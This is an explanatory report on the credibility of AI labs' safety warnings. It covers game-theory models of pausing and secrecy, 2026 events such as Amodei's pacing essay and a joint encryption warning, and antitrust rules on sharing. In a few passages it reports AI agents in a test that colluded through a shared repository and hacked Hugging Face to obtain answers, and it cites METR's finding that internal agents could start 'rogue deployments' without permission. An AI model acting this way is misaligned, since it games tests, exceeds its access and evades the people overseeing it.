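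An example that is not from the paper shows how this fear can raise a threshold. Suppose a lab would lose 100 units from a disaster with its own model, and a safety project would prevent the disaster. The lab loses 10 units by undertaking the project if its rival does the same, but 40 if it acts alone, because the rival pulls ahead. A lab that is sure its rival will join should act once the risk of disaster exceeds 10%. If it expects to act alone, it should wait until the risk exceeds 40%. At a risk of 25%, both labs may fully believe the warning and still do nothing, because each expects the other not to act.

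The paper's other result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by selecting results that make a warning look more severe. A developer that publishes only its harmless test results does the reverse. Suppose that a test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if a model is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is not, and that a rival initially thinks danger is 10% likely. If the rival knows that the lab ran only three tests and all were alarming, its estimate should rise to 88%. But if it knows that the lab ran ten tests and would show any three alarming results it got, its estimate should rise only to 26%, because a harmless model produces at least three alarming results in ten tests about a third of the time. An honest lab that ran only three tests may meet the same scepticism, since it cannot prove that it ran no others.

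The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. This probably requires a model of similar ability and the means to run similar tests. The condition is awkward because the competitor best able to check a warning is also the one the sender would gain most from slowing down. That competitor might also have found the danger soon anyway, in which case the warning mainly saves it time.

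The paper also uses the model to assess how well current early warning systems resist manipulation. It adds a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). If labs agreed on such a score before running their tests, a sender would presumably have less freedom to pick the most frightening results.

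### Why an admission is easier to believe

A company that admits its own failure has less to gain from being believed. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that the AI agents began communicating through a shared software repository, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the test's answers. In August, OpenAI reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and the admission gave investors, regulators and customers a reason to think less of it.

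A developer's admission of a mistake can be more convincing than its warning of danger if false admissions are much rarer than false warnings. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has seen a serious danger. If the developer would issue a warning 90% of the time when it had seen one and 60% of the time when it had not, a warning raises the competitor's estimate only to 14%. Suppose the competitor also thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer has made a serious mistake. If the developer would admit to one 40% of the time when it had made one and 2% of the time when it had not, an admission raises the estimate to 69%.

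OpenAI lost less by admitting the hack than it might have, because it could not have kept the hack quiet for long. Hugging Face was the victim, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also investigated it. An admission is better evidence of candour when nobody else would have discovered what it reveals.

An admission is also evidence only for the events it describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the Hugging Face hack as one of two main reasons to call for slower AI progress (Amodei, 2026). He worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's report made the hack easier to believe, but the forecast was Amodei's own judgement, based mostly on a competitor's failure. He did say that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he asked every leading developer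 to act as if the hack had happened to it.

Some disclosures of danger also advertise a model's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated its Astra model as a critical hacking risk and initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The rating may have impressed investors, but the restriction reduced what OpenAI could sell. A competitor should therefore give more weight to the restriction than to the rating.

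### The dispute over motives in 2026

Amodei's essay of September 2026 asked companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Critics soon asked who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, allowed that Amodei's concern might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. US Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies "begging" for regulation seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse", though IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* notes that he did not explain what he thought they hoped to gain.

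The American Conservative argued that strict rules would burden new companies far more than wealthy, established ones and create an AI cartel. Townhall's *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) argued that requiring a central gatekeeper would make it effectively impossible to develop open-source AI, whose developers release their models for anyone to modify. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) went furthest, claiming that Anthropic and its associates would control the institutions that did the regulating. These are opinion pieces by opponents of the proposals, and none has direct evidence that the warning was insincere. They do show that Anthropic had a motive, which makes its word alone less persuasive.

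According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, rival leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI instead expressed support. They had reason to look out for a trick, so their support is some evidence against the idea that Amodei was trying to hold them back. But it doesn't weaken the charge that incumbents would gain at newcomers' expense, because all of these companies are incumbents.

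Some of the best evidence that the fear is sincere comes from employees. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company that wanted only to impress investors would be unlikely to choose that message. Still, sincere people can be wrong, and a competitor needs to know whether the danger is real.

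A company can also support a warning by giving something up. Vance advised developers who thought they were building Frankenstein to stop. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed in September that none of the companies supporting Amodei's proposal had named a model it would delay, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models that month. However, Anthropic had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Such a delay is a large sacrifice if it is real, but competitors cannot easily check it because they do not know when Anthropic originally planned to start.

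Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, but sometimes does not.

Lobbying is another test of a company's sincerity, because a company that wants restraint should accept rules that bind it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said publicly that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Axios also reported OpenAI's position that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

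Chinese officials had a further reason for suspicion, because in the same essay that called for global cooperation, Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He urged a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the warning fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). Amodei may well have believed both that AI was dangerous and that a Chinese lead would make it worse. But Chinese readers would probably have found the warning more credible if it hadn't come with a request to weaken their industry.

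Fear of falling behind was an obstacle as well as disbelief. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters." His argument does not depend on whether the warning is true, so better evidence would not have answered it. The labs in the early-warning model similarly fail to act on compelling evidence because they fear losing their position. Beijing's response is closer to the paper's other problem, in which a listener suspects the sender of exaggerating the danger, and better evidence might have changed minds there.

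### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They urged everyone to switch to those standards sooner.

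Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to check, because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered keys. The AES result was harder, because it only made an attack faster. A computer-checked proof could help, but experts would often still need to confirm that it proved the right statement.

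A company can sometimes prove that an attack works without revealing how, for example by forging signatures for keys that outsiders have generated, but only if the attack is fast enough to run. The December weaknesses were not an immediate threat, so such a demonstration may have been impossible, or the companies may have thought it would reveal too much. Most people therefore had to judge the warning by other evidence.

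The separate discoveries were most informative to the two companies. Each had seen its own models find weaknesses, so it needed little trust to believe that the other's had too. This is close to the early-warning model, in which a rival can nearly verify the evidence for itself. Everyone else had to take the companies' word that the discoveries were separate. OpenAI and Anthropic also did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, so one finding may not confirm the other in detail. Still, a false claim would have required the two companies to cooperate, even though either could later have exposed the other. Their chief executives are rivals, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the companies rarely issue joint statements.

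Governments gave outsiders a better reason to believe the warning. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and on 2 December the National Security Agency warned that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, as CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported. He gave no specifics, so outsiders have to rely on his agency's reputation. But the agency sells no AI models and had no obvious reason to make two American companies look good.

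Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, also said his company had received a briefing and the matter was "a big deal", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. His statement might persuade engineers who trust Cloudflare more than they trust governments, though a security company can benefit when customers worry about security.

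OpenAI and Anthropic backed their words with a commitment, bringing forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is a moderately costly signal, since they would have had to switch eventually. Outsiders can partly check whether they meet the date, because anyone who connects to a public server can see what kind of encryption it uses.

The warning was also easier to believe because of what the companies asked for. Beyond the prestige of the discovery, they gain little if a bank or a competitor upgrades its encryption. In the terms of the biased-sender model, their interests were close to the listener's. The upgrade also made sense without the warning, since security agencies had recommended it for years. A listener who suspected exaggeration could therefore still follow the advice at little risk.

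People who believed in the discovery disagreed about its urgency. The NCSC urged organisations to act but kept its 2031 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Whitehouse thought this was soon enough, although he encouraged anyone who could move faster to do so. The two companies were aiming for a date more than three years earlier.

A Chinese AI developer would have less reason to trust the American and British agencies, and it had no access to the evidence. However, it could use its own models to search for similar weaknesses, and it could upgrade its encryption without falling behind its rivals. If the same two companies asked it to stop training its next model, it would have to give up far more based on their word.

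## How secrecy and the race for a lead undermine trust

A developer that believes a warning may still refuse to slow down, because it cannot see whether its rivals are slowing down. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and use game theory to work out why a joint pause is so difficult.

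### Why each firm would rather stop second

In their model, two firms improve a dangerous technology at the same steady speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have.

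Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology does not advance past a certain level in any equilibrium. Beyond that level, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, because the extra profit no longer justifies the risk. Either firm can therefore stop there, confident that the other will notice and follow.

This confidence weakens if news of a stop arrives only after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival. If the average delay is long enough (more than 15 time units in the paper's numerical example), there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to go second, because the second to stop gains a small lead before it learns that the other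 has stopped.

### Three zones of trust

A firm may also doubt whether its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it learns. In AI, this type could include a company whose leaders do not believe in the danger. In their model, trust is the probability that the rival is willing to stop, and the technology is already so dangerous that two willing firms would both stop today if each were sure the other was willing.

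The table applies their formulas to the same numerical example, with an average delay of two time units.

| Trust | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Neither firm ever stops |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Willing firms may stop at once, or may race forever |
| Above 17.4% | Willing firms may still race forever, but the chance of this has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises |

At 50% trust, for example, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4.4%.

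The thresholds are this low because the example assumes that disaster strikes after one time unit on average while the race continues. Racing forever is therefore worth little, and even a small chance of a joint stop is valuable. A lower hazard requires more trust. If the hazard were 0.6 per time unit instead of 1, every equilibrium would end in disaster unless trust exceeded about 38%.

Faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose trust is 8.3% and each firm, if willing to stop, plans to do so today. Either could instead keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting protects it from falling behind a rival that never stops, a benefit worth 0.40 on average in units of current profit. But if the rival does stop, waiting prolongs the danger, and faster detection reduces that harm by shortening the wait.

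| Average delay | Expected cost of waiting for proof | Expected gain from stopping first if the rival then follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.08 | Both can stop together |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | Neither stops |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.42 | A willing firm can afford to stop first |

With a delay of 4, a firm that waits loses more than the 0.40 it saves, so both firms can stick to the plan. With a delay of 1, waiting loses less than it saves, but stopping first is still too risky. A firm gains enough from its rival's quick response to stop first only when the delay is very short. At this level of trust, neither firm ever stops if the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3.

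By analogy, somewhat better monitoring could lead every AI developer to wait for proof that the others had paused. The result assumes that stops are permanent, but a real developer can resume training. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, the threat of doing so might sustain either an earlier stop or a longer race.

### How long progress can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh wrote their next paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), in response to Amodei's call to pace the frontier. In their model, firms can slow down, pause and start again. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g*. If either firm's capabilities exceed the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster; otherwise there is no danger. Pacing means both firms advance exactly as fast as the threshold.

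A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant *h*. If *h* is below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), firms cannot sustain pacing, because the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger. If *h* is between that level and (1 − *g*) × α, both pacing and racing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

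Fudenberg and Koh then add secrecy. A firm's progress stays hidden for a lag *L* before the firm deploys the improved model. The progress brings in profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only at deployment. Each firm paces until it discovers that the other has not, and then races forever.

A firm that secretly races therefore gets a head start of *L* before its rival responds, and it keeps the resulting lead afterwards. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount the future. In units of initial profit, secret racing is worth

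*B*(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(*r* − α + β*g* + *h*)*s*) d*s* + e^(β(1 − *g*)*L*) × ∫_*L*^∞ e^(−(*r* − α + β + *h*)*s*) d*s*.

The first integral covers the time when the rival is still pacing, and the rest covers the race that follows. Permanent pacing is worth *P*(0) = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). A longer lag makes secret racing more attractive, so pacing survives only up to the lag *L* that solves *B*(*L*) = *P*(0).

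Take *g* = 0.5, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3, which are illustrative values. Pacing is then worth 5, and secret racing is worth

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*hL*))/*h* + e^(−*hL*)/(*h* + 0.1).

Setting this equal to 5 gives *L* = −ln[10 × (1 − 5*h*) × (*h* + 0.1)]/*h*.

| Hazard *h* | Value of secret racing, lag 1 | Value of secret racing, lag 6 | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
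| 0.12 | 4.97 | 6.49 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 4.37 | 5.58 | 3.1 |
| 0.18 | 3.90 | 4.88 | 7.1 |

Firms can sustain pacing under more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because a disaster would also hurt a firm that cheats. Whether a firm cheats therefore depends partly on how dangerous it believes the technology is. With a lag of 3, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.15 will pace, but one that believes it is 0.12 will cheat, and its rival may not know which it believes. A convincing warning about the danger could therefore help sustain pacing even if it didn't reduce secrecy.

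Slow progress on safety makes secrecy harder to tolerate. If the safety threshold rose at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.15 would fall from 3.1 to 1.2, because a pacing firm would have to give up more growth. These lags are in the model's time units and cannot be converted into months for real companies.

Firms in both models cannot send messages and learn only from what their rival does, so applying the models to safety disclosures is an inference. A developer that was secretly racing would also claim to be pacing, and the claim alone would not shorten the lag before its rival discovered hidden progress. A disclosure helps only if it reveals that progress sooner and the rival believes it.

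Early disclosure doesn't need to expose a cheater every time. At a hazard of 0.15 and a lag of 6, secret racing is worth 5.58 and pacing fails. If early disclosure exposed the cheater after one time unit, secret racing would be worth only 4.37, and pacing would survive if the chance of such exposure were at least 48%. As in the honesty condition for repeated dealings, a higher chance of early discovery can make up for a long lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to an evaluator inside the company.

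### The gap between internal and released models

It is hard for outsiders to establish how long AI developers keep progress hidden. METR, which published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, has had the best access so far. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information about how the companies used them. The *Progress Report* confirms that a rival looking only at released models may not see a company's best work, but it gives no figure for how far ahead the internal models were.

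Other events of 2026 also show that developers use powerful models before releasing them. The OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face hack in July was unreleased, and so were the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December. These cases don't show how many months developers use such models before release.

METR's findings also suggest that hidden models matter more than Fudenberg and Koh assume. In their analysis, a capability is harmless until the firm deploys it. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. A rival could thus face danger from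 a model it does not know exists.

When progress was easy to check, the internal agents also completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The formal model assumes that a firm's top speed never changes, but if such work speeds up the development of the next model, a hidden lead may grow by itself, which would make secret racing more tempting. On the other hand, a cheater that runs dangerous models internally bears some of the risk before it earns anything from them, which makes cheating less attractive.

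METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of a single model at release. Periodic assessments would benefit rivals by limiting how long a company could hide a new advance. If an assessor examined the company's best internal models every three months and reported what it found, the limit would be about three months, provided that the company showed the assessor everything.

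### When revealing capabilities makes a race more dangerous

Although more openness about progress has mostly looked helpful so far, rivals who learn they are almost level may compete harder. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study this problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, but they model states racing to build a powerful military technology, so applying their analysis to companies is an inference.

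In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state has a given level of capability and chooses how much to invest in safety. Safety slows it down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety investment. The winner then uses the technology, and the more it invested in safety, the lower the chance of a disaster. A race is more decisive when a small lead in performance gives a bigger advantage. Each state also suffers to some degree if the other wins, and they call this degree enmity.

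If both states know each other's capabilities, the leader invests less in safety when its lead is smaller. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety investment equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety investment of 0.5 and so a 50% chance of disaster. A gap of 0.09 raises that chance to 90%.

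If capabilities are private, a state knows only its own and cannot adjust its safety to the gap between itself and its rival. A weak state therefore cuts corners in case its rival is stronger, even when the rival is weak too. Revealing capabilities reduces the danger if they turn out to be far apart and increases it if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer on average unless the race is highly decisive. In one simulation, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65% chance of winning.

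The missile race of the 1950s illustrates private information. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, apparently hoping the United States would conclude that it was too far behind to catch up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles quickly. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had only 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

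Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims. This is doubtful, because the United States also sped up after the launch of Sputnik, a public and undeniable demonstration. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute that reaction to how close the two countries were in the race, but American leaders in 1957 may not have known how close they were. Either way, the missile race shows the risk of a developer exaggerating its lead to discourage competitors, who may believe the claim and cut corners to catch up.

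It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. The frequent changes of leader up to mid-2026 suggest that a small lead has not settled much. If so, revealing capabilities would tend to reduce the danger. But if developers expect automated research to make a small lead permanent, they are in a decisive race. The most dangerous news might then be that a competitor's secret model is only slightly worse than one's own, and the leading companies have been close in capability.

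A developer could reveal how carefully it is working without revealing how capable its models are. But rivals that need to know whether it is keeping to an agreed pace must learn something about its capabilities. That information could deter cheating and also show a rival how close it is to taking the lead.

### How the prize for leading drives the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much of the rush to develop AI comes from the commercial prize for leadership. In the paper's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes sooner is more likely to win the prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

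The calculation uses a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months. If the labs instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

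Gan explains the difference by asking when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, waiting is worthwhile if the month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for the later payoff. A racing lab would wait only if the month lowered the hazard by about 8.3 points. About 7.5 of those points come from the prize, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it adds, and 0.25 from impatience.

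The prize's share of the gap in catastrophe risk is large partly because of how Gan sets up the calculation, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Gan assumes the racing speed and then makes the contest strong enough to explain it. The share also depends on the order in which one removes the two forces. Removing the prize first gives 91%, removing it second gives 39%, and the average is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the average falls to 44%.

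The prize for winning undermines trust because it gives a developer more to gain by deceiving its rivals. A lab that persuaded its rivals to slow down while it raced would improve its own chance of winning. If one of the three labs instead slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

Sharing capability findings would remove this temptation. Gan shows that if every lab published its findings at once, all would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. With the disclosures that Emery-Xu and colleagues study, by contrast, rivals learn how far ahead a competitor is, but the competitor keeps its lead.

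Labs fall short of this ideal because they publish late, which gives them a head start, and keep some research private. The model also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign rivals. If only one lab published, it would give away its lead.

### Why safety details can reveal trade secrets

A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Much of the evidence needed to check a safety disclosure fits this definition. Rivals can use details of elicitation to get more out of their own models. Test results from successive versions of a model show how fast training is improving it. Rivals who read a warning that a training method is dangerous learn that the method exists and probably works. Even a dated pledge to delay a release reveals part of the company's schedule.

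Gan's fitted contest model gives a rough estimate of how much a lab loses by disclosing. If three labs are tied and one publishes safety details that advance each rival by two months, the publishing lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to 30%, which lowers its expected payoff by about 5%. An honest developer might accept that loss to prevent a disaster, but not to prove a routine test result.

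Secrecy also gives a dishonest developer an excuse for withholding safety details. Suppose that 10% of developers have an alarming result and all of them withhold the details, while 30% of the others withhold theirs to protect trade secrets. A rival that sees missing details should then put the chance of an alarming result at 27%. If nobody had a legitimate reason for secrecy, the rival could be certain that the result was alarming. Because silence can be innocent, the unravelling that would otherwise force developers to disclose stops.

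A competitor that asks for more evidence may have mixed motives, since the details it needs to check a claim could also help it copy a method. A developer can reduce the risk of copying by sharing the result and the hazard but not the technique, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they withheld their methods for finding cryptographic weaknesses. But its rivals then have to take more of the claim on trust.

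## What antitrust law allows rivals to tell each other

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on and sometimes what they may tell each other. In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Its counterpart in the European Union is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Neither rule stops competitors from talking about safety, but safety disclosures often contain commercial information, such as how capable the next model is or when it will go on sale, which creates most of the legal risk.

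### How American courts judge an exchange

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a product does not break it. Courts judge agreements by one of two standards, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, so a court condemns them without considering their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

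An exchange of information may help prove a hidden agreement. If two developers tell each other when they plan to release their next models, and both then wait until spring, a court may infer that they agreed to wait. An exchange can also be illegal in itself if it weakens competition, because companies that know each other's plans can compete less without making a deal. Courts apply the rule of reason to such exchanges, and the Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that sharing information can also make markets more competitive.

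Information that rivals exchange about prices, costs, output and business plans is sensitive, while most technical facts are less so. Last year's figures are less sensitive than next year's plans because they are less useful for coordination. Details about one named competitor are more sensitive than an average of many because a company can respond to them more easily. Courts also consider who sees the information, since customers who see it too can use it to bargain. When the Supreme Court ruled against the Sugar Institute in 1936, it objected partly because the refiners had kept some of their statistics from buyers.

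Rivals can still break the law when they exchange information through a third party. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let an employee's lawsuit proceed against oil companies accused of sharing salary data through a consultant. The court considered how current and specific the data were and whether the public could see them.

### How European law differs

The European Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines, which cover cooperation between competitors, consider much the same features. They treat some exchanges as restrictions "by object", so the Commission does not have to prove harmful effects. Examples include exchanges about future prices, production capacity and features of future products that matter to customers. Companies can still defend an exchange under Article 101(3) if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary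 and does not eliminate competition.

Even receiving information can be risky. Under the guidelines, a single private message may be enough to violate the rules, and the Commission can presume that a company will take a competitor's plans into account if it accepts them. A developer that receives an unwanted email about a rival's launch should therefore reject it in writing and keep it from the product team.

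Technical discussions can also be illegal, as a case about car emissions shows. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the conduct. The companies had discussed technology that cleans diesel exhaust and agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. The Commission objected that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, but it did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as standardising the tank's filler neck. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on a common safety test, but they would risk breaking the law if they agreed that nobody would exceed a minimum standard of safety.

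Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies under EU law. They concluded that careful design should prevent serious problems, although they wrote before the 2023 guidelines. They also noted that EU law can apply to foreign companies with customers in Europe, and that fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### Four messages under these rules

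The table applies the general rules to four messages that one developer might send privately to another. The ratings are inferences, since the rules were not written for AI safety disclosures.

| Message | What lowers the risk | What raises the risk | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical vulnerability | It helps each developer defend its own systems | Details of an unreleased product | Low |
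| An incident report | It describes a past event | Customer names, or effects on the next release | Low to moderate |
| A test result on an unreleased model | It concerns only a danger | It also reveals how capable the product will be | Moderate |
| A planned release date | Customers already know it | It is secret, specific and about the future | High |

A message about a vulnerability might describe a prompt that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models. Rivals need the full technical details quickly, and antitrust law seldom limits or delays sharing them because they reveal little about prices or plans.

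Different sentences in the same incident report can carry very different levels of antitrust risk. After the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning training and its work on the Astra model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. A private message to competitors about how the agents escaped would have carried little risk. If OpenAI had also said how long work on Astra would stop, competitors would have learned when to expect a competing product. OpenAI could have described the escape without giving the length of the pause, but the length of the pause would have been better evidence of how seriously it took the hack.

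Test results are harder to separate from commercial information. A high score for finding software flaws suggests that a model could help hackers, but also that it will be good at programming. Felstead points out that access to unreleased models may let a competitor infer sensitive market information. A developer could reduce this risk by reporting only whether the model crossed an agreed danger threshold, or by sending the score only to the rival's safety researchers. European guidelines recognise a similar arrangement called a "clean team", whose members see sensitive information but do not make commercial decisions.

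Sharing a secret release date does almost nothing for safety unless a developer has promised to delay or rivals need to know how long they have to prepare for a new danger. A developer can avoid much of the antitrust risk by announcing the date to everyone, including customers. But if it promises a competitor that it will delay in return for a similar promise, the two have gone beyond exchanging information and agreed to restrict output, which a court may treat as illegal per se.

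### The guidance companies had and lost

For years, American companies had official guidance on how to exchange information safely. The best-known rule came from a 1996 policy statement on health care by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies. It described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with no provider contributing more than 25%, so that nobody could identify an individual provider's data. Companies in other industries followed the same rule. The Justice Department withdrew the statement in February 2023, partly out of concern that modern software could use even old, aggregated data to help competitors coordinate. The FTC withdrew it that July.

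The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors included safety zones too. As Felstead explains, one covered collaborations whose members together had at most 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. Neither would help the leading AI developers much, because there are so few of them. The guidelines' explanation of when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to an agreement that might otherwise be illegal per se could have been more useful to them.

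The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policies and did not reflect how the law had developed. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The law did not change, but companies lost an official account of how the agencies would apply it.

The agencies have not withdrawn their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An October 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, describes the statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, incidents and defences, but says it does not necessarily settle questions about capabilities, release timing or the pace of development.

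Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, known as CISA 2015, which exempts exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust law. The exemption covers threats to information systems and the data on them, which clearly includes the theft of a model but may not include a model that deceives its own developer. Felstead recommends explicitly adding AI to the Act or passing a similar law for it.

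The Act is also an unreliable basis for long-term exchanges because it is temporary. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Congress had left a renewal out of the defence act for 2026 and that a short extension of the Act would end on 30 January 2026. A developer would have to confirm that Congress had extended the Act again before relying on the exemption after that date.

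An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives research partners more limited protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government can also limit damages to the actual harm, instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead thinks joint safety tests and exchanges of technical benchmarks would probably qualify. Agreements to restrict output do not qualify, and the law protects only companies that make or carry out a contract.

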